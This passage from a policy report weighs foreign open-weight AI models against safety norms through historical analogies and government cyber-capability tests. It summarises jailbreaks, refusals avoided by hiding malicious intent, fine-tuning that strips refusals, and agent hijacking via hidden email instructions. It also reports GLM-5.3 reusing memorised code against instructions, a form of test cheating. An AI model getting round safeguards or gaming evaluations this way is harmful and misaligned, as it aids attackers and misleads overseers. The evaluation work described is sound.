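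Timing is another difficulty for the norm life cycle theory. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its tipping point, so a few years without Chinese signatures on the Seoul thresholds is weak evidence against the theory. But developers release new models every few months, so even a norm that took a tenth of that time would reach its tipping point only after many generations of open-weight models.

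## Earlier cases in which cheaper foreign suppliers stood outside an international norm

Foreign suppliers with lower prices or easier terms have put pressure on other international rules. After such suppliers appeared, US administrations loosened their limits on exporting armed drones and encryption software, and the World Bank may have softened its loan terms. By contrast, countries outside the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals joined it. Four well-known cases are not enough to tell how often each outcome happens, but they illustrate how hard it is to prove that foreign competition caused a change.

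### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement through which 35 countries limit exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States and six other countries founded it in 1987. The strictest guidelines apply to Category I systems, which include drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Under these guidelines, governments should have a strong presumption against exporting such systems and approve sales only on "rare occasions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

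China is not an MTCR partner, but in 1992 it agreed to follow the guidelines. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China exports Category I drones. A few sales might fit the guidelines' exception for rare occasions, but regular sales would break China's commitment. The United States had refused to sell armed drones to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) because of the MTCR, according to *Trump aims to sidestep another arms pact to sell more US drones*, a news report on the Iranian site YJC. Press and expert reports later described the UAE itself as an exporter of Category I drones, although its government told American researchers in 2018 that it neither made nor exported them.

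The United States loosened its own reading of the guidelines in stages:

- 2017 and 2018: It proposes to the other partners that slower drones should face lighter rules.
- July 2020: It acts alone and treats certain Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which removes the presumption of refusal. The Biden administration later keeps this policy.
- January 2025: President Biden loosens the controls further for certain partners with strong export controls of their own, as the Arms Control Association's *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (2025) reports.
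- September 2025: The State Department starts to review drone exports as it reviews exports of fighter jets, case by case. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) names the UAE and Eastern European countries as likely buyers.

There is good evidence that Chinese competition was one motive. Shephard Media's *Washington eyes meeting ahead of foreign drone sales* reported that officials were considering changes to help the United States compete with Chinese sales, and Al-Monitor (2020) linked the July 2020 decision to concern about China's defence ties in the Middle East. But Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, notes that American arms manufacturers had lobbied for the change for years, and they would have wanted more customers even without Chinese competition.

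The rule may also have been a poor fit for drones. Its founders were mainly worried about missiles, and reports by the research organisation RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that drones would help spread weapons of mass destruction. The Washington Institute's *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* welcomed the 2025 change while calling for updated standards and strong safeguards. Some loosening would probably have come anyway, though perhaps later. A stronger test of China's influence would check whether each American refusal was followed by a Chinese sale to the same buyer.

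The United States did not abandon the MTCR. Its 2018 proposal left the limits on cruise missiles and drone factories unchanged, and the dispute was largely about whether a drone counts as a missile or an aircraft. On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's argument, a dispute about how to apply a norm should do less damage than one about whether to have it. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that the change could later help to justify looser controls on conventionally armed missiles.

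### Development loans

The World Bank often makes its loans depend on reforms, a practice known as conditionality. Borrowers must complete "prior actions", such as changing a law, before the Bank's board approves the money. Until 2012 the Bank also set "benchmarks" to track progress, but in later years there was no penalty for missing them.

China lends to many of the same countries without asking for reforms of this kind. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wanted more transparency in return for reconstruction money. China offered 2 billion dollars backed by oil, repayable over 17 years, and Angola accepted. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, cut back a large Chinese deal and dropped mining assets as collateral because it would otherwise have lost debt relief from Western lenders. Chinese loans also have conditions,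 often requiring that Chinese companies do the work.

The World Bank has reasons to compete for borrowers. Earlier research cited in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* (Maroof, 2020) suggests that the Bank is under pressure to lend the money it raises and often judges staff by how much they lend.

Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, tested whether the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its projects in African countries the year after they received more Chinese aid. The study used the average number of conditions per project in 54 countries for each year from 1980 to 2013. The statistical model controlled for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected all of them in a given year, and factors such as debt and economic growth.

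Hernandez reported that World Bank loans carried 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Aid from established Western donors had no such effect, and after 2000 French and British aid was associated with more conditions. This contrast supports the competition argument because it suggests that the Bank was not simply easier on countries with other sources of money.

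The 15% figure is hard to interpret, however. In the working paper, Hernandez (2015) linked a similar figure, 16%, to a one-unit rise in the logarithm of Chinese aid. That multiplies the aid by about 2.7, a far bigger change than one percentage point. Maroof reads the underlying estimate, 0.15, as a fraction of a single condition, which would be a cut of 1% on a loan with 15 conditions.

The evidence is also more limited than the sample of 54 countries over 34 years suggests. The data on Chinese aid start only in 2000 and come from media reports because, as AidData's *Chasing China* explains, China does not disclose its aid projects through international reporting systems. The working paper's main model for China uses 126 observations, each covering one country in one year. The effect was no longer statistically significant in a version with fewer control variables.

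Later studies disagree:

- Maroof could not replicate the result exactly. With newer data and only the binding conditions, the effect in Africa was less than half as large (0.06), and there was no significant effect across 132 countries worldwide.
- Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, studied World Bank loans around the world from 2005 to 2018 and found no significant effect of Chinese aid. Countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations did receive fewer conditions.
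- McLean, in *Negotiating over Transparency*, looked at 807 projects from 2004 to 2017 and found that borrowers with closer ties to China accepted fewer conditions, including politically sensitive ones. Borrowers whose UN votes were one standard deviation further from China's accepted about 1.1 more conditions on public administration.

McLean's result suggests that borrowers use a Chinese alternative mainly to resist the conditions they dislike most, a pattern that an average over all countries and conditions could hide. But countries that vote with China tend to vote against the United States, so the two influences are difficult to separate. Part of the decline in conditions also has a simpler explanation. An official told Clark and Dolan that the Bank's own staff decided around 2012 to reduce the usual number from 10 or 11 per project to 7 or 8. Competition may have influenced that decision,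 but the interview doesn't show that it did. A small softening in Africa is plausible, but a worldwide one is doubtful.

China was a member of the World Bank throughout this case, so it was not a complete outsider. *China and the Global Economic Order* (Chin and Gallagher, 2025) describes it as largely a "rule-taker" for its first two decades of membership. Later, China pushed for changes from inside and made its own rules elsewhere.

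### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the United States classed encryption products as munitions and limited key length in exported versions, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. Shorter keys are easier to break because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key, common in export versions, has about a trillion possible values, and one modern computer can try them all in days.

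The strict rule on encryption exports was more American than international. COCOM, through which Western countries coordinated strategic exports, decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software. Most members followed that decision, but the United States kept separate rules (Koops, *Crypto Law Survey*, 2005).

The outside suppliers were foreign companies and programmers who published software for free. American companies complained that the export controls cost them sales and helped these competitors, and by the mid-1990s experts projected losses in the billions of dollars. Congress had already recommended as early as 1969 that export controls take foreign availability into account, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

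The government first tried to use the rules as leverage by making it easy to export products with key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key, and hard to export those without it. American law set no limits on using or importing encryption at home. Officials were counting on companies not wanting to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The Brussels effect works on the same reasoning, but it depends on access to a large market, while this policy depended on permission to export. Many companies instead sold weaker versions abroad or stayed out of foreign markets. The government then loosened the controls in several steps, and in January 2000 greatly simplified the rules for many products.

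Foreign supply was only one of several reasons why governments largely failed to control encryption. The Register's *EPIC surveys state of global encryption and snooping* (2000) cites political action, the growing impossibility of enforcing the controls and, most of all, the rise of electronic commerce. Foreign products made enforcement harder, but online shops and banks would have needed strong encryption even if every supplier had been American. Campaigners were also challenging the rules in court. The Register found no let-up in police efforts to obtain back doors, so governments had not given up their original aim.

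### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, requires countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When governments negotiated it, cheap suppliers outside the treaty were mostly a future danger. A country that refused to join could have attracted CFC factories from member countries and sold the chemicals to everyone else.

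The parties responded by banning trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They also agreed to draw up, within three years, a list of products containing the chemicals. Parties that did not object to the list would then ban imports of those products from non-parties within another year. According to Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, a non-party could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that it complied anyway. Negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the restrictions. Some had wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty, while others had mainly wanted to stop factories from moving.

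Membership became universal. *An International Climate Success Story*, by the Climate Leadership Council, an advocacy group, gives the trade ban much of the credit because the ban removed the competitive advantage of staying outside. But it also mentions technical support and financial aid for qualifying countries, which would have attracted poorer countries even without a threat. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the treaty's amendments. That supports a link between trade and joining but doesn't directly test the ban.

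Trade measures probably helped, but their share of the success is unknown. A successful threat is difficult to study because nobody has to carry it out. If most countries join before they lose any trade, researchers can't easily tell whether those countries feared the ban, wanted the aid or were worried about the ozone layer. Scientists had already reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and the United States had banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978. The trade measures also did not prevent a black market in CFCs.

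### How far the cases apply to downloadable weights

| Product | Can others copy it at almost no cost? | Can the supplier take it back? | Did the outsider join? | Could a large market shut out non-compliant goods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | No | Rarely, but it can monitor their use and refuse further sales | China promised to follow the guidelines but is not a partner | Hardly, because the buyers were governments that wanted them |
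| Development loans | No | It can refuse the next loan | China was already a World Bank member and also lent on its own terms | No, because borrowers chose the lender |
| Encryption software | Yes | No | No, the rules moved towards the outsiders | The United States did not try to restrict imports |
| CFCs | No | No, but factories can stop making them | Yes | Yes, apart from smuggling |
| Open-weight AI models | Yes, though large ones need expensive hardware to run | No | Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but most leading ones did not | Yes for hosted services, hardly for private copies |

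Encryption software is physically the closest match to AI models, and it is the case in which control failed most completely. However, strong encryption mainly protects its users, and online business came to depend on it, so governments had a growing reason to let it spread. They have no such reason to allow the spread of a model that helps attackers. Controls on encryption also had little left to protect once good encryption was available abroad. AI models improve every few months, so a safety norm can still delay the release of each new and more dangerous generation.

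The cases also involve different kinds of rules. The drone and encryption controls restricted who could buy a product. Such a rule loses much of its purpose when a foreign supplier will sell to the refused buyers, because it still costs domestic companies sales but no longer keeps the product from anyone. Most AI safety norms concern what developers do before release. An American company that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities still learns something useful if a Chinese competitor skips the test. Loan conditions are more like these norms, since they are requirements attached to a product, and the evidence on whether competition weakened them is mixed. But some AI safeguards, such as refusing certain requests or offering a model only to approved users, work like sales restrictions. If the drone and encryption cases are a guide, companies will loosen these safeguards first.

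Customers' motives also differ. Governments that borrow from China may be trying to avoid the World Bank's conditions, whereas most people who choose a cheap open-weight model probably want a low price or private hosting. A closed developer could win many of them back by cutting its prices and would gain little from weakening its safeguards. Malicious users want to avoid the safeguards, but they are unlikely to be important customers.

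A supplying government has much more control over drones and loans than over published weights. China can approve or refuse each drone sale and each loan, so another government can pressure it over a particular buyer. A developer that publishes weights decides once for every future user, including criminals whom no government would knowingly supply.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case, but its main tool, restricting trade with countries outside the treaty, is hard to apply to open-weight models. Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs, and a factory that loses its foreign customers loses income every year. A developer that gives its weights away loses income from a ban only if it also sells services in the country that imposes the ban.

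The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that complied with it would have one advantage for AI, because a Chinese developer could qualify through its conduct without joining a Western agreement. But a country could prove its compliance by reporting how many tonnes of CFCs it made and used, and AI safety has no comparable unit of measurement.

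## Laboratory tests of capability and safeguards

AI safety has no simple unit of measurement, but government institutes score models on fixed sets of tasks. Their results matter most for the claim that foreign models bypass safety norms. That claim holds only if an open-weight model is capable enough to replace a closed model with safeguards, and its own safeguards are weak or removable. Laboratory tests can measure both, but they can't show whether anyone has used a model to do harm.

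Most published tests deal with cyberattacks, where a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. The main testers are UK AISI and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The lag in months

Testers measure how far a new open-weight model lags behind closed models in capability by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases.

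UK AISI's July 2026 comparison used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, web attacks and finding software flaws. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight normally required an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

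The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated company network. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and attacking it requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work.

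The range of four to seven months comes from two different kinds of test and is not a margin of error. UK AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has few networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

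CAISI calculates the lag with item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together, then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4-Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

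Using this method, CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks, two of which were not public, before seeing the results. On one of the non-public benchmarks, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4-Pro 44%. On a public test of school mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4-Pro 97%. A developer that mainly reports results from tests like the mathematics one will seem to have nearly caught up.

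CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method and agrees with UK AISI about that model's lag in cyber tasks.

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the tests covered | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Five subjects, including cyber | GPT-5 | About 8 |
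| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four subjects, including cyber | GPT-5.2 | 6 |

Both models were closer to the frontier in cyber tasks than in general ability. This is a safety concern because an average across all subjects would understate how close they were in the area attackers care about.

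Some tests show no lag. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security researcher's essay, describes ten scenarios based on unpublished flaws that the researcher's team had found, including one at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, did better than Opus 4.6 in these scenarios. Ten scenarios are too few to overturn the larger studies, but a model that is months behind on average can still be better at a particular task.

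### Writing working attack code

UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later tests of exploit writing partly answer that question. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its maker didn't intend.

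ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 points depending on how far the exploit gets, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, the most dangerous result.

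UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, both well below the leading American models. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

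On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because nobody is defending it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately included a route through it.

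These results suggest values for k in the earlier displacement example, where k was the usefulness of an unguarded model relative to the frontier. Kimi K3's k would be about 0.6 if measured by average steps completed. It would be about 0.15 if measured by completed attacks, since Kimi K3 completed one in ten and the best closed models completed six or seven in ten. For arbitrary code execution, it would be zero. A skilled attacker who can finish the attack may find the partial progress useful, but someone relying on the model for everything would usually fail.

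GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, did much better at writing exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview on behalf of Anthropic. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

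GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's exploit-writing results about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. That gap fits the estimate from CAISI, which put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems and described it as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

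GLM-5.3 was further behind in attacks with many dependent steps. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate test. Another closed model completed 12 of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The sets of scenarios differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference alone.

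### Why one model gets several scores

GLM-5.3's results also show that a test can be badly misleading if the setup is wrong. When Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on the model in October, its first average was 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, mostly concerning the model's access to its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average then rose to 8.34 points, the highest of the three models compared, and it ran arbitrary code on seven tasks.

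On 2 October, the same institute had reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That finding was based on GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 more than a month earlier, so the finding was already out of date when it was published.

Here are the ExploitBench scores as a percentage of the points available:

| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI together | Japan's institute |
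|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 24% | 18% at first, then 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Not tested | 32% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | No separate score given | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 61%, best of three attempts | Not yet released | 4% at first, then 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | No separate score given | Not tested |

Apart from the failed first run on GLM-5.3, the testers agree fairly well. They all rank GLM-5.2 last, and their scores for it are within a few points of each other. But the 61% and 57% in CAISI's column don't show that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Mythos Preview, because counting the best of three attempts raises a score.

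Mistakes in a test's setup usually make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. An attacker with the weights can keep trying different tools and settings for as long as they like. The Japanese institute therefore cautioned that failing to find an ability in one setup doesn't prove a model lacks it.

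Other problems make models look stronger than they are. ExploitBench uses known flaws, which a model may have read about in training. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that Irregular's staff had inserted into open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of its successful runs, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Sometimes the remembered code gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models draw on remembered code too, and UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so memory and cheating probably distort absolute scores more than the lag between open and closed models.

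A high ExploitBench score also doesn't mean that a model can break into someone's computer through Chrome, because the test runs V8 alone. A real browser confines V8 in a protected area called a sandbox, which an attacker would have to escape too.

### What an attempt costs

UK AISI also compared prices. A network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are for runs of equal length, not for equal success, and V4-Pro got less far than the others. A fairer comparison takes only the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

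| Pair of models | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 was about two and a half times cheaper than its closed counterpart, and V4-Pro about 45 times cheaper. For an attacker who repeats the same attack against thousands of targets, a 45-fold difference in price could matter more than a few months' difference in capability.

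The cost advantage is much smaller against cheap American models. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller closed model of similar ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Chinese models are called "low-cost" partly because people often compare them with the most expensive American ones.

Newer models need more tokens for harder work, but the work is still affordable. 日本時事新聞 reported that running all 41 ExploitBench tasks with GLM-5.3 cost the Japanese institute an estimated $679, or about $17 per task. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

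These prices are all for a developer's hosted service. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running GLM-5.3 privately at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. The cheapest way to use a model is therefore not the most private, at least for the largest models.

### Refusals on a server and on a private copy

Testers usually measure capability and safeguards separately. When UK AISI and CAISI measured capability in the Kimi K3 test, they switched off the filters around the American models to find the most that each model could do. CAISI did the same in its capability tests of GLM-5.2 but left the models' own trained refusals in place. The public versions of the closed models have the filters.

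The lag is therefore measured against a version of the closed model that ordinary customers can't get. A criminal choosing between the available versions may find an open-weight model that is four months behind more useful if the closed model's filters stop the attack.

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, and it resisted moderately well when CAISI added public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build an exploit step by step and stated no malicious purpose. This suggests that an attacker could avoid refusals just by not saying what the exploit was for.

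GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so this result shows how readily the model answers such questions, but not how useful its answers would be.

GLM-5.2 did well in tests of agent hijacking, which matters more to its users than to outsiders. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in something like an email so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. Attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model were more successful, but GLM-5.2 still resisted them better than other open-weight models, though less well than the American closed ones. A year earlier, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model had been 12 times more likely than leading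 American ones to follow such instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The two models come from different companies, so the results don't establish a trend, but they are evidence against the view that all Chinese models are equally insecure.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, found that V4-Pro on DeepSeek's own service refused direct requests for dangerous help, but that people with little skill could get around nearly all of those refusals.

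These prompt tests are also limited when the weights are public. A refusal rate from a hosted service reflects any filters the host has added, so it is weak evidence of how a private copy would respond. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to match what a person would get by downloading it, but tested only the unaltered version. It therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

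In Anthropic's tests, the original GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Claude models did, Tom's Hardware reported. After Anthropic's researchers altered a copy, the refusal rate fell to 6%. Customers who saw only the first result would have learned very little about what a criminal could do with the model.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. According to a December 2025 press release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK AISI found a way around the protections of every system it tested. But finding a general jailbreak took the institute's testers minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, about 40 times as long. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces general jailbreaks even against the best-defended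 systems.

The block rate b in the displacement example is therefore below 100% for every closed model, and it varies by company. Fasano and colleagues report that simple attacks that succeeded against GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product, and only against simple attacks, so the result doesn't show how well Claude would resist the best ones. The developer of a closed model can still respond after an attack succeeds, and this difference from open models is more lasting.

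Filtering training data is one safeguard that stays with a model after download, at least at first. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version, according to The Indian Express. The filtered version still did better than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of its abilities without reversing it. UK AISI had published no test of K3.1 Pro by late November. It had tested the same method on open-weight protein models and found that filtering worked well there but might not survive fine-tuning.

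### The testers' interests

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI companies to win customers. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers have good reason to be careful with CAISI's choice of tests and its headlines.

CAISI's actual measurements are more credible. It has published results that favor Chinese companies, including V4-Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI's separate tests also found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 in cyber tasks. The joint test of Kimi K3 partly addresses the worry about bias, since a second government endorsed the results. But it was not an independent replication, and Britain is a close American ally whose institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI on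 security. The Japanese result may be more persuasive, because the institute corrected its own setup and then ranked a Chinese model above an American one.

Anthropic has a commercial interest too. It sells closed models, so it benefits if people think open-weight rivals are dangerous. The American government, by contrast, would rather say that Chinese models are far behind. Yet Anthropic's comparison with a model announced in April and CAISI's estimate both put GLM-5.3 about four months behind.

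A bigger weakness is that these studies mostly compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. Because the models differ in both nationality and openness, the comparison can't show which accounts for a safety problem. NIST's 2025 evaluation did include OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, but as one of the American reference models. To isolate the effect of a model's origin, testers would have to compare Chinese, American and French open-weight models of similar ability, including altered copies.

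### The lag as preparation time

UK AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. That time is useful mainly to defenders with access to the newest closed models, who can use them to find and repair weaknesses first. On this view, a norm of restricting the most dangerous models can be worthwhile even if foreign developers ignore it, because it gives defenders a few months to prepare.

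Mythos Preview is the best example so far of a restricted release helping defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Those vulnerabilities might otherwise have remained undiscovered until attackers had a model of similar ability. GLM-5.3 followed in August.

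Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone has written a patch and users have installed it. ExploitBench gives the model both the vulnerable program and the patch, so a good score means that the model can use a published patch to work out how to attack people who haven't installed it. An organisation that updates its software twice a year could miss a four-month window completely. The Japanese institute has proposed that companies use results from such tests, together with existing data on vulnerabilities, to decide what to patch first, but it hasn't tested whether this would improve their choices.

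A four-month lag can also represent very different amounts of progress. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, leading closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, a four-month lag would mean tasks about 2.5 times as long. A shorter lag therefore gives defenders less time but does not necessarily bring open-weight models closer in ability.

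The lag is also only an estimate from past releases, and defenders can't know how long the next lag will last. Between June and August 2026, Z.ai went from a model that never ran arbitrary code on ExploitBench to one that did so on seven tasks in the Japanese test. Anyone who had planned around GLM-5.2's results would have had about two months to adjust.

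## Adoption data and whether rules travel with the models

Displacement depends on how many users switch suppliers. Laboratory tests can't measure this, and adoption data gives only a rough estimate. Chinese open-weight models have most of the market by some measures and only a few percent by others.

### Downloads and derivatives

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. A year earlier, the Chinese total was 97 million, just over half the American total.

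The Chinese share is smaller when the count includes every model on the site, even those from individuals with no clear home country. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% on that basis for the year to March 2026. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gives 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the American 15.8%. Much of the difference between the two Chinese figures is probably real growth, though the counts may also differ in method.

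Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of these downloads. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). But Hugging Face had counted only 2.045 billion downloads since the start of the year, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba's figure is almost 50% higher, perhaps partly because the company also distributes models on its own platform, ModelScope. Qwen leads by either count, since Hugging Face recorded 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

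Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model file, so a software company whose automated tests fetch the same model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, but a cloud company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Nobody can measure how much work people do with copies on their own servers.

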